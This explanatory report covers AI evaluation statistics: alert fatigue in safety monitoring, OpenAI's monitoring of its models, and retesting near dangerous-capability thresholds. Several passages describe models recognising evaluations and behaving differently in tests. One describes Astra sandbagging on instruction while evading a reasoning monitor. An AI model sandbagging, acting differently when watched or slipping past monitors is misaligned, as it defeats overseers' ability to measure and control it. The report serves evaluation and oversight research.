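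To measure the bias, evaluators can rerun part of a test with an added line like peralice's, which shows how strongly the model reacts to being told. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given benchmark, so evaluators can check whether a new version is easier to recognise than the old one. Developers with access to a model's internals can also try to counteract the bias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

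A model is less likely to recognise continuous evaluation as a test if the evaluation samples live traffic, because the requests are real. When several models carried out the original Codex tasks, only 0.76% of cases showed awareness of evaluation. Sending a fixed set of test prompts every hour doesn't have this advantage, since a model can recognise them as easily as the prompts in a six-monthly round.

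## What false alarms cost the people who answer them

When an alarm goes off, someone has to find out whether the model, the test or chance caused it. If most alarms are false, the people who check them may become slower or less careful with the real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) suggest three measurable signs of it: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mistake for attacks, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift.

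False alarms outnumber real ones mainly because real changes are rare. Suppose a developer checks 50 safety measures every day at the 1% significance level, four real changes happen each year, and the checks catch 90% of them. The 18,250 checks a year would produce about 182 false alarms and 3.6 real ones, so under 2% of alarms would be real. At the 0.01% level, if the checks caught 70% of changes, there would be 1.8 false alarms and 2.8 real ones a year, and about 60% of alarms would be real.

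These figures assume the checks are independent. If one odd batch of responses affects several measures, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters. The statistical methods described earlier can limit false alarms to a chosen rate, but someone still has to decide how many the staff can handle.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that monitors computer networks for attacks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which related to successful attacks. It raised no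 alert for 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

About half of those alerts were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A stricter statistical threshold would not remove these alarms. An AI developer would get one if a chatbot began refusing more medical questions because the company had deliberately changed its policy.

### How people respond to too many alarms

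Some of the best field evidence comes from hospitals. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for 210 hours in all. They timed how long a nurse took to respond to a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They compared this with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

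| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The study was observational and too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how much other work the nurses had. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant in either setting. A slow response can also be sensible, since a nurse who knows a child's sensor keeps slipping has less reason to hurry. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) found an average response time of over ten minutes in a children's hospital where less than 1% of alarms needed action.

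Repetition seems to matter as well as volume. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 clinicians whose software showed them drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians were overloaded with uninformative messages and had not simply grown used to them. But this study was observational too, and Ancker and colleagues cite other studies that found no link between the number of alerts and how often clinicians overrode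 them.

A randomised experiment with security alerts found less harm than the hospital studies. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers each judged 50 alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer but did not miss significantly more of the real attacks. However, each person in that group saw only seven real attacks, which makes a difference hard to detect.

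The median share of escalated alarms that were real fell from 80% to 33%, mostly because there were 7 real attacks to find instead of 25. With that change alone, a group that judged each alarm just as well would have scored between 30% and 40%. Both groups made the right decision about three times in four. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms take up time but provides little evidence about fatigue, particularly as it lasted under an hour. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* reports that analysts in the laboratory become biased towards seeing no threat when false alarms are common, and notes that few researchers have studied this in real workplaces.

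Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and approved or refused an AI agent's commands. In each session, one request was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

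Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers weren't risking their own work, and those who got through 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

Clearer warnings may help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. An alarm about a safety score should therefore show the responses that changed as well as the new number.

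### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded a monitoring system in which software examines suspicious activity before any person does. According to OpenAI's August 2026 post on pacing model development, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These use progressively more computation to examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

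OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. With an ordinary approval request, by contrast, a tired reviewer's easiest choice is to let the agent continue.

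This monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It also covers all other use of Astra with tools, because of what OpenAI found about that model's hacking ability. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as running the models it monitors, though this varies between workloads. The company has not published how often the pages are false alarms, which will largely determine whether staff keep taking them seriously.

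The system looks for individual incidents, while a rerun evaluation estimates a rate. One confirmed data theft is enough reason to stop a training run, however rare such thefts are. But a count of incidents doesn't show whether a model has become more dangerous. Flags could double from 10 to 20 a month because agents did twice as much work, or because OpenAI made its classifiers more sensitive. To estimate a rate, the company would have to count the monitored sessions and check a random sample of those that raised no flag.

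The two kinds of alarm also differ in urgency. A data theft in progress may need a response within minutes, but if the evidence of a one-point rise in a chatbot's violation rate took six weeks to build up, the evaluator can usually wait another day for a second sample.

### What the remedies cost

Taking a second sample is often the way to reduce false alarms with the least effort. After an alarm, the evaluator collects fresh responses and notifies staff only if the result crosses the limit again. Rechecking the original responses would only reproduce the same chance variation. The table applies this and two other remedies to the example of 50 measures, assuming that the second sample also has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of real changes.

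| Rule | False alarms reaching staff per year | Real changes reaching staff per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level | 182 | 3.6 | 2% |
| 0.01% level | 1.8 | 2.8 | 61% |
| 1% level, confirmed on a fresh sample | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64% |
| 1% level, triaged by a language model | 18 | 1.7–2.3 | About 10% |

Confirming each alarm with a second test catches more real changes than using the stricter level, with the same number of false alarms. It requires about 186 extra tests a year and delays each alarm, and a short fault may end before the second test. It also doesn't prevent false alarms caused by a change in the judge.

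Automated triage, in which a model closes alarms it considers false, looks much worse in the table. The last row uses error rates from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), where a language model closed about 90% of false security alerts but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey had tested such tools in real operations.

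Using automation only to rank alarms is safer than letting it close them, and *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes this approach for alarms about AI agents. Ranking saves less work because every original alarm stays in force.

Human review removes false alarms, but it also dismisses some real ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts recognise 90% of attacks. When the team goes from minimal review to checking every alert, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. Adding a review stage therefore makes sense only if the benefit of removing false alarms outweighs the harm of missing real ones.

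Severity tiers reserve urgent pages for the most dangerous measures and leave the rest for a weekly meeting, for example, but someone has to judge the severity in advance. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how well severity separates real alerts from false ones in eight sets of security alerts. Severity alone would rank a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one about 72% of the time. Adding information about how numerous, varied, rare and irregular the related alerts were raised this to 92%. Four of the five networks that supplied the data were built for testing, so the gain in a working company could be smaller.

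Developers can also group related measures, so that an update that affects five refusal scores produces one alarm instead of five. This would reduce the repeated messages that Ancker and colleagues linked to lower acceptance. If developers sort the 50 measures into ten groups of five and run one test per group at the 1% level, the expected number of false alarms falls from 182 to about 37. But if only one of the five scores changes, averaging the group makes the change harder to detect. When the scores have equal and independent noise, the change is less than half as large relative to the noise as it would be in that score alone.

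Staff who are tired of an alarm may switch it off in the circumstances that keep triggering it. Each such exclusion may be reasonable, but few people go back to remove them. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. An expiry date on every exclusion would force someone to reconsider it, though this would mean repeating some work.

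Each alarm also needs a named owner who knows how the measure normally behaves and has the authority to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing overseers with relevant expertise and rotating them between tasks to limit fatigue. But each new owner has to learn which fluctuations are normal. An owner who is also responsible for releasing the update has an incentive to dismiss the alarm as false.

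An alarm budget is the number of false alarms that staff agree to investigate, and the evaluator uses it to set the alarm limits. A budget of one a month across 18,250 checks a year allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.07% per check. If the developer doubles the number of measures, it has to either halve that rate, which makes each measure less sensitive, or find more staff. The budget should only be used to set the limits in advance, so staff should still investigate a thirteenth alarm in a year budgeted for twelve.

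Training and new settings may not fully restore people's attention. In an intensive care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses handled 38.9% of alarms effectively before they received a manual on managing alarms and 46.9% afterwards. Other differences between the two periods may have contributed to the improvement. A pilot project in another unit, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

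### When a miss could be a catastrophe

Supporters of sensitive monitoring can reply that a catastrophe would do far more harm than any number of wasted investigations. In the example, moving from the 0.01% level to the 1% level catches 0.8 more real changes a year and adds about 181 false alarms, or 226 for each extra catch. If each false alarm costs $40,000 to investigate, as assumed earlier, the looser level is worth using when a missed change causes more than about $9 million of harm, which a model that helps someone build a weapon could easily do.

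Whether a more suspicious check is worthwhile depends heavily on how common real problems are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two ways of using an AI overseer to check a set of work in which half the items are flawed. The more suspicious method reduces misses from 1.4% to zero but raises false alarms from 39% to 60%, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

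If the extra alarms at the looser level make staff dismiss too many real changes, that level is not justified, however harmful a miss would be. Staff get alarms for 3.6 real changes a year at the looser 1% level and 2.8 at the stricter one. If they wrongly dismiss more than 22% of the 3.6, they will act on fewer real changes than they would at the stricter level, assuming they would dismiss none there.

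*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person approving an AI agent's actions. When the worst misses counted 50 times as much as a false alarm and the reviewer never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything for review. When the reviewer instead became steadily less reliable after 25 decisions, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of actions. This result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

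A developer can avoid much of this conflict by using the looser level only where a miss could be catastrophic. If 3 of the 50 measures stay at the 1% level and the other 47 move to 0.01%, staff will face about 13 false alarms a year, 11 of them from those three measures. That is roughly one a month, few enough that the developer could pause the affected activity each time while someone investigates.

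## Retesting when a score lies near a capability threshold

Missing a dangerous capability could be catastrophic, and tests for these capabilities lead to a yes-or-no decision about whether the model has reached the threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Noise hardly matters if the model is far from the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%. A model with a true success rate of 30% will almost never score 50% by luck. But a model at 48% will reach the threshold about 38% of the time, and one at 52%, as in the earlier example, will fall short about 30% of the time.

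Missing a dangerous capability can lead to harm that withdrawing the model will not undo, while adding safeguards too early inconveniences legitimate users until the developer relaxes them. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a miss would do 20 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards once the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

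### Showing that a model is below the threshold

A developer can presume that a model is below the threshold until a test shows otherwise, or presume that it is above. Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 tasks and the threshold is again 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so the test doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Presuming that the model is below lets the developer carry on as before, while presuming that it is above requires safeguards. The presumption that it is below also gives the developer a reason to run small, noisy tests, because they rarely show that a model is above the threshold.

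Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial that partly relied on the first presumption. Twenty biologists with doctorates designed new laboratory workflows, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic decided in advance that the threshold required a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. If there were ten people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, at least about 1.25 standard deviations. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly consider any single plan likely to succeed. Anthropic also found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, though a trial this small could easily miss one.

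OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports the second presumption. It says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It also notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, although a high score on them does not prove that the model has it.

Even a precise low score may not rule out a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in its first evaluation. With better scaffolding (also called a harness), the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

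Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle, which is that evaluators can rule out misuse if they are better than attackers at eliciting the capability. Evaluators may have this advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, and if nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. They also think the exception does not cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

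A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught under 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

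### How large a margin to leave

A developer that wants to show a model is below the threshold should compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit instead of the score. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 42 of 100 tasks. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 42 + 1.645 × 4.9, or just over 50%, and the developer should act as if the model had reached the threshold. If the model had solved 168 of 400 tasks, also 42%, the upper limit would be about 46%, and sampling error would no longer be a reason to act.

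Because of this margin, developers will sometimes apply safeguards that a model doesn't need. With 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 45% has only a 24% chance of scoring low enough for the developer to rule out the capability. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is about 94%. Under this rule, a developer that wants to avoid needless safeguards has a reason to run a larger test.

Engineers use similar margins, called guard bands, when they check manufactured parts. Suppose a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm thick and a gauge is accurate to within 0.02 mm. Under the international standard ISO 14253-1, a supplier needs a reading of about 9.98 mm or less to prove that the shaft meets the limit, and a customer needs about 10.02 mm or more to prove that it is too thick. A reading between those values proves neither claim.

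AI evaluators have no reference model whose full abilities they know, so they cannot measure how much their elicitation misses. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so the developer has to use judgement to add a margin for what elicitation misses. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its governance framework but, like Google, does not give their size.

Anthropic used a wide middle zone in its virology tests for Opus 4.6. A score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3, the company's third level of safeguards, and a score above 80% established that need. A score in between called for more evaluation.

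### Retesting only the unwelcome results

More runs narrow the margin of error only if the evaluator counts all of them. Suppose a model is above the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring below it in any one run. If the developer reruns the test after each high score, stops at the first low one and allows up to three runs, the chance of getting a low score is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The developer may have a plausible reason for each rerun, such as a bug in the grader or an unusually lucky attempt. But if it checks low scores less carefully for errors, its final results will be biased towards finding the model safe.

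The table compares this practice with rules that fix the number of runs in advance. It also shows what happens to a model that is below the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring above it on each run. It assumes that the runs are independent.

| Rule | Chance of clearing a model above the threshold | Chance of flagging a model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 20% |
| Rerun after a high score, up to three runs, and accept any low score | 49% | 0.8% |
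| Average three runs | 7% | 7% |
| Run three times and clear the model only if all three scores are low | 0.8% | 49% |

Averaging makes both mistakes less likely. The last rule is much safer if a miss would be catastrophic, but it adds unnecessary safeguards to about half of the models in the second group. None of these rules helps if poor elicitation lowers the score in every run.

The previous section suggested confirming routine alarms with a second sample. This is also selective, because only alarms lead to a retest. It is still reasonable for routine monitoring, because the developer fixes the rule in advance and can calculate how many real changes it will miss. Near a dangerous capability threshold, however, requiring two high scores would raise the chance of missing the model in the table from 20% to 36%.

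A better confirmation plan treats high and low scores alike. For example, a developer could decide beforehand to run the test four more times whenever the first score is within 5 points of the threshold on either side. It would then compare the upper confidence limit for all five runs with the threshold. If the developer finds a bug, it should apply the correction to every run, including those with reassuring scores. Better elicitation is a good reason to retest a low score, but the developer should not average the new result with the old one, which came from a weaker test.

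The newer version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built for Astra shows how to retest an unwelcome result without hiding it. OpenAI published both the original perfect score and the results on the 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

### Average, best attempt or success rate

The right score depends on how someone would use the capability. The best of several attempts is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and can tell which attempt worked, as with many software exploits. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 99.9% in 30. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 9 of 10 long hacking challenges at least once, which shows what a patient attacker might achieve. Its average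 success rate per attempt was 59%.

The success rate of a single attempt matters more when failures are expensive or hard to recognise. Someone may spend weeks following a laboratory protocol before discovering that it is faulty, and having five protocols is less useful if nobody can tell which one works. In one trial, Anthropic therefore counted the critical errors, out of a possible 18, in experts' protocols for making a virus. In earlier rounds, it had regarded an average of fewer than 4.5 errors as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be more capable to cross it. Experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the model would not have crossed either threshold.

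An average is suitable when the threshold describes ordinary, reliable work. A model that could replace a junior researcher would have to do most of the job well on most days, so one excellent result in 30 attempts would not be enough. Using the best result is a useful precaution when ruling out a capability, because if the best result falls well short of the threshold, the average must too. Anthropic ran each of its automated autonomy tests 30 times and in most cases reported the maximum. For many dangerous-capability tests, it also used whichever training snapshot of the model scored highest.

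The best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so the developer has to choose that number before setting the threshold. On one virology task, Opus 4.6's best score in five attempts was 0.79, just under the 0.8 needed to show that ASL-3 safeguards were necessary. A sixth attempt could only have raised the best score or left it unchanged. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards anyway.

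### What the system cards disclose

The system cards for Opus 4.6 and Astra contain several results near a threshold.

| Test | Threshold | Reported score | How the developer scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, hard programming tasks | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 | Average of ten trials |
| Opus 4.6, AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Weighted average across tasks |
| Opus 4.6, influenza task | 0.8 | 0.79 | Best of five attempts |
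| Astra, practical biology questions | 80% | 63.33% or 90.00% | Refusals counted as failures or as successes |

Neither card's text gives confidence intervals for these scores. For the programming tasks, the number of trials is enough for a rough check. An average of 21.24 out of 45 is 47.2%. If the 45 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, the one-sided upper confidence limit is at least 51%, regardless of how the variance divides between tasks and trials. Anthropic therefore could not rule out a true success rate above 50% on such tasks. This had no practical consequence either, because the company already met the requirements attached to that threshold.

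In Astra's biology test, how refusals are scored matters more than sampling error. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63%), with an upper confidence limit of about 75%, below the 80% threshold. But it refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. More runs would not show whether 63% or 90% is closer to Astra's real ability, but testing a version trained not to refuse could. OpenAI treated Astra as High, the lower of its two thresholds, for biological and chemical risk.

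Both companies report uncertainty more fully for some other tests. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks and for its sandbagging experiments. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in one programming benchmark 15 times, split into three batches run at different times in case timing affected the results.

The cards also report that, after improving its software for detecting cheating, Anthropic found 11 suspect solutions in one version of a web-search test. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and eight of the 11 solutions were still correct. Because Anthropic reran only problems that the model had apparently solved, the score could not rise. It fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which is unimportant for a product benchmark. On a dangerous-capability test, the same procedure could move a model from just above the threshold to just below it.

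### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Without waiting for September's confirmation, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. These safeguards were therefore in place during the weeks of further testing, which delayed Astra's release until 3 September.

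The final decision depended mainly on how OpenAI interpreted its definition of the Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These successes prove that Astra can do such things at least sometimes, and failed reruns would not disprove that.

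It is less clear whether they amount to "many" systems. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower classification, but it chose the higher one, which was consistent with its view that tests show only the minimum a model is capable of.

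OpenAI also relied on judgement to set the Critical threshold for biology, which it concluded Astra had not reached. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's best score was 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting one was difficult. If the right threshold were 0.40, measuring Astra's score more precisely would not reveal the error.

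### How Anthropic decided about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. On one task, it sped up code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model exceeded that mark.

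Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with them. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After these follow-ups, Anthropic counted none of the 16 as believing the model could become such a replacement within three months.

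This retesting was selective because Anthropic did not ask the other eleven employees to reconsider. METR, an outside evaluator, treats the follow-up as a minor problem in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so "zero out of 16" was inaccurate.

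METR was more concerned that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey results would still have shown nobody who thought it likely. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

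On 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report, written to the standard the policy would have required had the model crossed the threshold, arguing that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". AI R&D-4's other required safeguard, a higher level of security, was already in place. Anthropic thus prepared for the possibility that its determination was wrong, much as a developer would under the upper-limit rule.

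Later determinations are hard to compare with this one because the thresholds changed. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. In April, Anthropic clarified that its new research threshold concerned a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities advance. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

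Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concludes that the model had not crossed the research threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher biological threshold.

In November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company (Slashdot, *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's judgement about the new model's autonomy. He agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.
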